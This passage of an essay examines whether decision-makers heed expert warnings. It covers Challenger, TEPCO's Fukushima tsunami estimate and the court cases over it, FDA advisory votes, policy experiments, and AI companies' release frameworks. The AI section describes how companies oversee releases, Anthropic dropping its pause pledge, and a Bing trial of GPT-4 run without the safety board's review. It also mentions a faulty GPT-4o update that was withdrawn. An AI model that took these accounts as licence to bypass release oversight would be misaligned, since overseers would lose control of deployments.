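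The charts persuaded the people who first had to act on them. Lund wrote a recommendation not to launch, and Kilminster backed it. Thiokol reversed that recommendation after NASA's managers asked for proof, which a graph of past flights could not have given, though it could have shown a trend. A good graph might have answered the point about the 75°F flight and made the reversal harder to justify. It would not have reached the senior officials responsible for the launch, because nobody told them about the disagreement.

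### What the launch officials were not told

| Official | Position | What he knew of Thiokol's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | Took part in the teleconference |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Took part, and chose not to tell Aldrich |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Heard that some at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and that everyone now agreed |
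| Arnold Aldrich | Head of the shuttle programme | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |
| Jesse Moore | NASA's head of space flight | Nothing |

At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the dispute over the seals, which had ended minutes earlier. Mulloy later explained that the seals were a matter for his own level of management, that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved the dispute, and that the launch broke no rule. But the engineers were worried about a danger that no NASA rule covered, so a manager who reported only breaches would never have passed their concern on.

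The Presidential Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts, including the earlier O-ring damage, Thiokol's original recommendation and another contractor's concern about ice on the launch pad. In its formal findings, the Commission was more cautious and said only that the launch "might not have occurred when it did" if the doubts had been communicated clearly. Thomas testified that he would not have launched below 53°F, and Lucas that he would have objected if he had known how many of the engineers were opposed. Neither could easily have testified otherwise after seven people had died. But Lucas had heard about the original 53°F recommendation at about 5 a.m. and did not pursue it because he had seen the signed fax.

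Lucas's reaction suggests that a summary of the dispute might not have been enough for Aldrich or Moore either. By morning Thiokol's written advice was to launch, and a busy official reading it would have assumed that the experts had settled their differences. To understand the risk, he would have needed to know that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

### The 15.7-metre estimate

TEPCO's managers were considering whether to keep running the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had already operated for decades, without stronger protection against the sea. They faced no deadline like Challenger's launch date.

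In 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body of earthquake and tsunami experts, published a long-term forecast. It gave a roughly 20% chance of a tsunami-causing earthquake of about magnitude 8 within 30 years, somewhere in a wide zone off the Pacific coast that included the waters off Fukushima. TEPCO later had a subsidiary calculate how high a tsunami from such an earthquake would be at the plant. The result was up to 15.7 metres, according to Greens Japan's *【論説】東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a political party's protest against one of the later court rulings. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO had designed its defences for a tsunami of 5.7 metres.

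On July 31, 2008, TEPCO executives decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before committing to new defences. The company gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The executives had a serious argument for waiting, because the estimate depended on such an earthquake being possible off Fukushima, and experts disagreed about whether it was. The society was an obvious place to send the question, since Japanese utilities already used its method for assessing tsunamis. The estimated height was close, but the earthquake that struck was magnitude 9.0, far stronger than the one in the forecast.

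Even someone who fully trusted the forecast might have thought a short delay was acceptable. If the 20% risk was spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of such an earthquake between the July 2008 decision and March 2011 was about 2%. The chance of one that threatened the plant was lower, because the forecast covered the entire zone. But a risk that would be tolerable if it could only delay a repair may be intolerable if it could cause a meltdown. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that more than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026, fifteen years after the accident.

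### How a request for more study keeps an option open

When Thiokol's managers reversed the engineers' advice, they had to state a new position and sign it. TEPCO's executives could keep running the plant without saying that the 15.7-metre estimate was wrong, because they could treat it as a serious question and send it to suitable experts. A request for more study looks like a decision to wait, but it lets a dangerous activity continue if that activity is already under way.

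Doubt about the evidence therefore helped TEPCO's executives, as it had helped the supporters of bombing North Vietnam in 1966. An operator that can wait for proof of danger may carry on as before while experts argue, and arguments about rare earthquakes may never be settled. If it has to prove that the plant is safe, it must reduce output, build defences or shut down in the meantime.

More study can still be the right choice, because a sea wall built for the wrong tsunami wastes money and may protect the wrong side of a plant. A request for more study is more convincing if the decision-maker says beforehand which result would lead to action, sets a deadline, and takes cheaper precautions in the meantime. At Fukushima, these might have included watertight doors around electrical equipment. Without such steps, outsiders can't tell whether the decision-maker wants more evidence or is politely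 refusing to act.

TEPCO staff apparently saw the delay as a refusal. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, published by the anti-nuclear campaign group CNIC, recounts testimony from seismologists and TEPCO employees that the company could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the ground the plant stood on. CNIC also maintains that the executives delayed and rejected measures that employees had requested and the executive committee had approved. The executives' defenders would answer that a company may reasonably reconsider an expensive plan when the science behind it is in dispute. Japanese judges considered this disagreement for more than a decade.

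### What the courts decided

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Acquits three former executives of criminal negligence |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Finds the state not liable to evacuees |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Orders four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Upholds the acquittals |
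| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Makes two acquittals final, the third defendant having died |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Cancels the order to pay 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2026 | Supreme Court | Dismisses appeals by several groups of evacuees |

Public prosecutors had declined to charge the three men. A citizens' panel that reviews such decisions voted twice to proceed, so a court-appointed lawyer prosecuted them. The allegations included the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The trial court doubted that anyone could consider the 2002 forecast "objectively reliable", and acquitted them. Law professor Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, thought the Supreme Court's final decision was to be expected from earlier Japanese negligence cases.

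TEPCO shareholders, who sued on the company's behalf, had more success at first. In 2022 Judge Yoshihide Asakura found that the company's leaders had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami (Fortune, 2022). The judges in that case thought the executives could have prevented the disaster by taking due care, according to The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs*. The civil and criminal courts considered largely the same warning, but a criminal conviction requires stronger proof, so both results could have been correct.

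That explanation no longer works after the Tokyo High Court, under Judge Toshikazu Kino, overturned the compensation ruling on June 6, 2025. The court found that the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) gives the reasoning). MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, a copy of an Associated Press story, reports that the judges did not consider the long-term forecast "pressing data" that required immediate measures. But Greens Japan quotes them as also saying that nuclear operators have a public duty to prevent accidents using the latest knowledge, and that the executives should bear great social responsibility. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

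A standard of "pressing data" puts the burden of proof on the person giving the warning, much as Marshall's managers did in 1986. The standard is easier to justify in court, because judges should demand more evidence before ordering people to pay 13 trillion yen or sending them to prison than a manager needs before building a wall. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely and extremely damaging. A court can reasonably answer "not much" without approving of the delay. The rulings therefore settle whether the executives broke the law, subject to the shareholders' appeal, but not whether they decided wisely.

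The cases against the government depended on whether an order from the regulator would have prevented the accident. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that it would not have, so the state was not liable whether or not the forecast had made the tsunami foreseeable (Japan's Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024) summarises the judgment). If that is right, the plant might have been lost even if the 2008 estimate had changed TEPCO's decision, because engineers would have built defences for the predicted tsunami, which differed from the one that came. The trial judges in the shareholders' case, however, had thought that proper precautions would have worked. There is no such doubt about *Challenger*, because postponing the January 28 launch would have prevented the accident that day.

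Evacuees have continued to win money from TEPCO. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* explains that the lower-court rulings left standing in January 2026 had ordered the company to pay damages and cleared the government. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reported a settlement that August. On September 2, the Osaka District Court again cleared the state but awarded some of a group of 221 evacuees about 90 million yen in total, out of the 2.9 billion sought. Zhang (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that they planned to appeal. Caixin reported that the Sendai High Court, ruling on another group's claims on October 16, also ordered TEPCO to pay.

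These awards are weak evidence about the 2008 decision. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage whether or not it was at fault, so a court can compensate evacuees without deciding that anyone should have acted on the estimate.

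## How often expert advice is followed: drug panels and trials with officials

Drug approvals can show how often leaders follow expert advice, which famous disasters such as *Challenger* and Fukushima can't. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put hundreds of medicines before panels of outside experts, who usually vote in public, and researchers can compare each vote with what the agency did next. Economists have also run experiments in which some officials received research findings and others did not.

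### How a drug panel works

A company cannot sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The agency's scientists review the trials, and for some drugs it also convenes an advisory committee. Most members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and others represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA can add temporary members who know the disease. FDA reviewers publish a briefing document before the meeting, the company presents its case, and the committee votes on questions written by the FDA.

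Most votes are on whether to approve a new drug. Others are on whether to approve a new use for a drug already on sale, strengthen its warning, or withdraw it from the market. The votes don't bind the FDA, which can approve a drug that every member rejected.

### Two counts of the votes

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 at which committees voted on medical products. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive after a favourable committee vote. In the rest, it was more lenient than the committee. It disagreed more often with divided committees than with united ones. Media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no apparent difference.

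Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, counted 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with the FDA's actions, and 262 of them (88%) matched. When the FDA disagreed with its advisers, it was more likely to approve a drug they had rejected than to refuse one they had supported, which seems to contradict the earlier study.

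The two teams' results probably differ mainly because they waited different lengths of time before counting. Zhang and colleagues stopped after one year. Daval and colleagues counted votes on new drugs after one year and again in November 2022, when they left out eight votes that later votes had replaced.

| Votes on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
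| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 of 30 | 20 of 25 |

After one year, the FDA was stricter than the committee in 73% of disagreements, almost the same share as in the earlier study. By late 2022, it was more lenient in 80%. Over time, companies whose drugs fail can run another trial or answer the objections. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. An approval years after a negative vote may rest on evidence the committee never saw, so it doesn't necessarily mean the FDA ignored the advice.

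The FDA seldom asked the advisers about the new evidence, though. It held a second vote on only eight drugs. The advisers opposed six of these in the first vote and supported them in the second, and the FDA approved all eight.

### Why agreement is not influence

Votes and decisions would sometimes agree even if they were unrelated. In the one-year figures, committees favoured about 69% of new drugs and the FDA approved about 63%. At those rates, unrelated votes and decisions would agree about 55% of the time (0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37). They actually agreed 86% of the time, so they are clearly connected. But the committee and the FDA's scientists read the same trials, so a drug that plainly works would persuade both even if the FDA ignored the committee's vote.

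Suppose the FDA and its advisers consider 100 drugs. If they already agree on 80 before the meeting, and the FDA gives way on six of the other 20, they end up agreeing on 86. If they start out agreeing on only 55, and the FDA gives way on 31 of the other 45, they also end up agreeing on 86, even though the advisers changed about five times as many decisions.

Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may often convince the FDA or accurately predict what it was already going to do. They also say the FDA may organise meetings to favour the decision it wants. It could do this because it writes the questions and chooses which drugs go to a committee. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and an earlier study they cite found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. An agreement rate therefore doesn't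 cover most of the drugs approved recently.

An agency can also avoid consulting its expert panel when it expects a refusal. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the FDA authorized it without reconvening the committee. When votes support its decisions, the FDA cites them in public statements, which is the legitimizing use of expertise that Boswell described.

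Conditional votes are more informative than plain yes-or-no votes. Committees advised the FDA to wait for trial results before approving two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but it approved both without waiting. When another committee gave the same advice about using pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer, the FDA waited, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

The briefing documents record what FDA reviewers thought before the vote, so a study could find the meetings where the committee contradicted the reviewers and check whose view the final decision matched. Daval and colleagues did not make this comparison. The comparison would miss cases in which the FDA's staff disagreed among themselves, as they did over aducanumab.

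### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. The company later analysed more complete data and found that patients on a high dose had declined somewhat more slowly in one trial, while the other showed no benefit. The drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but experts disagreed about whether this helped patients.

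The FDA's neurology office viewed the drug favourably, but an agency statistician dissented. On November 6, 2020, the office asked 11 advisers whether the successful trial could be the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. Five found strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying biology of the disease, and six were uncertain.

On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway, but on a different ground. It used accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug that improves a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The measurement was amyloid. Officials had told the committee the previous November that they were not treating amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so the advisers never voted on the basis for the approval.

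Aducanumab would rightly be classed as a disagreement in both counts, but the vote may still have had some effect. In December 2022, two committees of the House of Representatives reported that the FDA had considered ordinary approval for about nine months before switching to the accelerated route after only three weeks of review. If the vote made ordinary approval harder to defend, it helped lead to an approval that required another trial instead of an unconditional one. The House investigators also criticised the unusually close cooperation between the FDA and Biogen, which had jointly written a briefing document for the advisory committee.

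Three advisers resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues. He had reason to care how the FDA treats its advisers, though anyone can check the study's counts against public minutes.

Hospitals and insurers also had to make decisions about the drug, and they could read what the FDA's advisers had said in public. In 2022 Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Some large hospitals had already refused to give the drug. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, citing its business priorities rather than safety or effectiveness.

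Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* said the FDA's overruling of its advisory committees was uncommon and reported a consultancy's finding that the agency agreed with them 86% of the time from 2017 to 2022. This is partly why there was outrage when the FDA approved aducanumab against its committee's advice.

### The panels in 2025 and 2026

The FDA's new leaders in 2025 doubted that they needed the committees. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that George Tidmarsh, who ran the agency's drug centre, said in September that he was considering ending meetings on specific drugs because they were redundant and took too much work. He later appeared to back away from this, and he resigned in November.

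The investment bank Jefferies calculated that the FDA went against three of the votes at that year's seven meetings. It approved two drugs after negative votes and rejected one after a positive vote. That is a disagreement rate of 43%, compared with Jefferies' figure of 16% for 2020 to 2024. The difference could be due to chance, because if the true rate were still 16%, three or more disagreements in seven meetings would occur about 9% of the time.

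The FDA also held two "expert panels" that summer, on antidepressants during pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics called them one-sided. If an agency chooses speakers who already share its view, their agreement with it is not evidence that they influenced it.

No FDA advisory committee met on a drug for nine months, until April 30, 2026. That day, advisers voted 6–3 against AstraZeneca's breast cancer drug camizestrant and 7–1 for a new use of its drug Truqap (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). In June, a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year. Alvarado (2026) calls this a dramatic turnaround in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. In July, another committee narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides. According to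 Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, this was a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., although substantive evidence for the peptides' safety and benefits was lacking.

Two votes on consecutive days that month show why judging a committee's influence requires knowing the FDA reviewers' position. The reviewers had found that the main trial of deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in boys with muscular dystrophy, failed to meet its goal. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns* reports that the committee agreed and voted 9–3 against the therapy. If the FDA then refused approval, either the reviewers' finding or the committee's vote could have been the cause. The next day, the same committee voted 10–3 for RP1, a melanoma treatment that the FDA had rejected twice and whose trial the reviewers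 called "not interpretable". If the FDA then approved RP1, the vote would be a more plausible cause.

Even so, a difference between one year's agreement rate and the next may have little to do with the advisers, because the FDA's decision-makers have changed so often. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* describes how the commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May and temporary leaders began reversing decisions made under him. They had agreed to reconsider RP1 before the committee met, then let their August 2 deadline pass without announcing a decision. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, reported that the agency got another acting commissioner in December.

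### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

The surest way to learn what leaders would have done without a report is to give it to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Research Affects Policy*, at a 2016 convention for Brazilian mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that reminder letters increase the number of people who pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. The researchers asked municipal staff 15 to 24 months later whether their municipality was sending reminders.

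In the group that received no invitation, 32% of municipalities had reminders. Attending the talk raised the chance of having them by 10 percentage points. Very roughly, of every ten mayors who attended, three would have had reminders anyway, one had them because of the talk, and six still did not. Being invited raised the chance by only about four points, because most invited mayors did not attend.

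This is real influence, and the random choice rules out most other explanations. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation, with no studies behind it, might have worked as well, so the result doesn't establish that the evidence made the difference.

In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then saw a study's result. On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, though about a quarter did not move at all. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but less than the difference in size warranted.

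### Cities that ignored their own trials

The mayors were hearing about other people's research, but officials often don't adopt changes even from trials they helped to design in their own departments. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 such trials in 30 American cities. A team of behavioural scientists had helped the cities to test small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested change in only 27% of cases.

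The trial results made little difference to which changes cities adopted. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that clearly worked and 25% of those that appeared to make things worse. Changes with larger effects were adopted more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Whether the city had already been sending the letter mattered most. When the trial altered an existing letter, the city kept the change in 14 of 21 cases. When the trial introduced a new letter, the city kept it in six of 52 cases and otherwise usually sent nothing. The gap between the two rates was 55 percentage points, compared with the 11 that academics and behavioural scientists had expected.

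DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the words, while a new letter needs someone to organise it every time. The researchers did not randomly assign cities to old or new letters, so hidden differences between cities could contribute to the gap, but it remained in comparisons of trials within the same city. When asked what would help them adopt more of the successful changes, city staff pointed to leaders making adoption a priority and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

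### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people treat welcome and unwelcome findings alike. They surveyed 400 policymakers, aid staff and researchers, most of them at development bank workshops and offices. Each person estimated how much a hypothetical programme would raise school enrolment. They then saw results that were, at random, better or worse than they had expected, and estimated again. The weight that someone gives the new results is *k* in

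new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

so a person who ignores the results has a *k* of 0, and one who adopts them completely has a *k* of 1. A rational person's *k* depends on how precise the results are compared with what he or she already knew. It does not depend on whether they are welcome.

In one of the main comparisons, *k* was about 0.17 higher for good news than for bad news. When Vivalt and Coville counted only answers with a *k* between 0 and 1, the gap shrank to about 0.08 and could have been due to chance. The Brazilian officials showed no such tendency, so it is too early to conclude that leaders generally discount bad news.

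People also paid too little attention to uncertainty, although this result was weaker. In a simulation based on these habits, someone who read six studies expected a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while a rational reader would expect 4.1. The range they considered plausible was 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2. Policymakers began with more confidence than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes. But researchers had much the same biases, so experts who write reports may need the same warning as the leaders who read them.

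### What carries over to dangerous options

The Brazilian experiment supports presenting findings directly to the decision-maker, because more than six in ten invited mayors never heard them. This probably applies as much to a warning about a rocket as to advice about tax letters.

Inertia may also affect decisions about dangerous projects, as it did with the city letters. If so, experts will find it easier to keep an option from being used, or to add a check to an existing procedure, than to get a new precaution built. Robert McNamara could refuse nuclear strikes in Vietnam without setting up anything new, whereas TEPCO's executives would have had to pay for new defences and organise the work. This is a guess, because no trial has tested advice about precautions such as sea walls.

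Neglecting uncertainty could do more harm in decisions about dangerous options than in decisions about school programmes. A leader who thinks the range of plausible outcomes is narrower than it is will misjudge the average slightly, but may entirely miss a small chance of catastrophe.

These adoption rates do not apply to the earlier cases. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters because they were cheap, easy and uncontroversial, and mayors did not have to give up a prized project to send them. The studies also measured average effects on many people, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had to judge a single launch. Most of the advice in these experiments was to do something useful, while the experts in the earlier cases mainly wanted leaders to give something up.

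Drug approval is a closer comparison, because a bad drug can kill people and a refusal can cost a company a lot of money. But the law requires the company to prove that its drug works and keeps the drug off the market until the FDA acts, so following a negative vote requires no new step. The FDA also doesn't own the drugs it judges, whereas NASA's managers and TEPCO's executives were deciding about their own projects. There is little reason to expect them to follow expert objections as often as the FDA does.

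## How AI companies decide on a release, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

An AI company usually decides for itself whether to release a new model, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new medicine. The AI company also runs most of the tests and employs most of the people who interpret the results. The largest AI companies have adopted safety frameworks, written policies that link test results to safeguards and release decisions. These focus on catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update with a different kind of fault. Some of its expert testers had sensed that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update because the measurements looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

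### From a test result to a release

The company first tests a model for dangerous abilities. Its staff compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. If a model may have reached a threshold, staff check whether the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, are strong enough. Internal safety specialists then make a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and the board of directors oversees the executives. With a major release, the company usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests and the reasons for releasing the model.

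A weak test can make a model look safer than it is and so distort the decisions that follow. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated what the model could do.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can also require judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

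### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI explained when it revised the framework in April 2025 that the group may advise releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's top executives can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

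The revised framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so it needs such safeguards during development too. Both results hold the model back only until OpenAI's executives judge the safeguards sufficient.

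Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", and found experts divided over the new version of its policy. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. More importantly, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It promised to check first that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

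In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second framework to address new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the first as its foundation. That August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a company spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. On either account, the advisers and the people who supply their evidence work for the executives they advise.

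### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

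The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. It makes sense to require their approval in this case, because a company under commercial pressure could use the argument to justify almost any risk. The policy doesn't explicitly let either body reverse other decisions, though a board can normally overrule its chief executive.

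Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. If it starts using a risky model internally between reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This review comes too late to change the decision. When Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, it publishes a separate analysis.

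For most of Anthropic's thresholds, crossing one leads to safeguards and a published argument, not a halt. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Models cross that threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

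Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' gains into one, and those gains multiply. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which together count as a ninefold increase. Two such years in one would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

With such a model, Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations:

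- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing, and it expects to lack that information in many cases. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told prospective investors it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That announcement did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

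### Google DeepMind and the differences

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, along with earlier alert thresholds that give staff warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a critical capability level, staff must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A corporate governance body must accept the safety case before general release. The framework does not name one executive who makes the final decision.

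| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Top executives | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | No explicit power, but the board and trust must approve some reports | Not specified |
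| What forces a delay | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | A highly capable model, in two competitive situations | A critical capability level without an accepted safety case |

All three companies let insiders decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original scaling policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026, when it introduced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

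Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told TIME that there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

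This reasoning is strongest if rivals would ignore a pause and if the company does more good at the frontier than it would by stepping back. But every leading company can use it at the same time, each citing the others as its reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to stop. Anthropic's answer is to promise to match careful competitors and to support regulation that would bind everyone.

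In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever its own arguments persuaded it that the benefits exceeded the risks. He still thought breaking the commitment openly was more honest than quietly changing the policy just before a release. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints about the company. Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

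The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could rewrite it and eventually did. It was still useful because Anthropic would have had to break or change a public promise before continuing, while employees and journalists were watching. The new policy partly replaces this constraint with disclosure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptably high, even if it proceeds. Such a report would inform readers of the danger without requiring anyone to stop.

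Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. This is evidence that a company may slow down even without a pledge to do so, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy.

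### The Bing test in India

Approval rules work only if people ask for approval. In 2022, before any of these frameworks existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review major releases of OpenAI's technology. Late that year, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that Microsoft had started it without the board's approval.

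A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. This could have happened without anyone meaning to defy the board, since a small trial can seem too minor to count as a release. OpenAI later made a similar misjudgement about an update that it expected to be subtle.

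### What changed in GPT-4o

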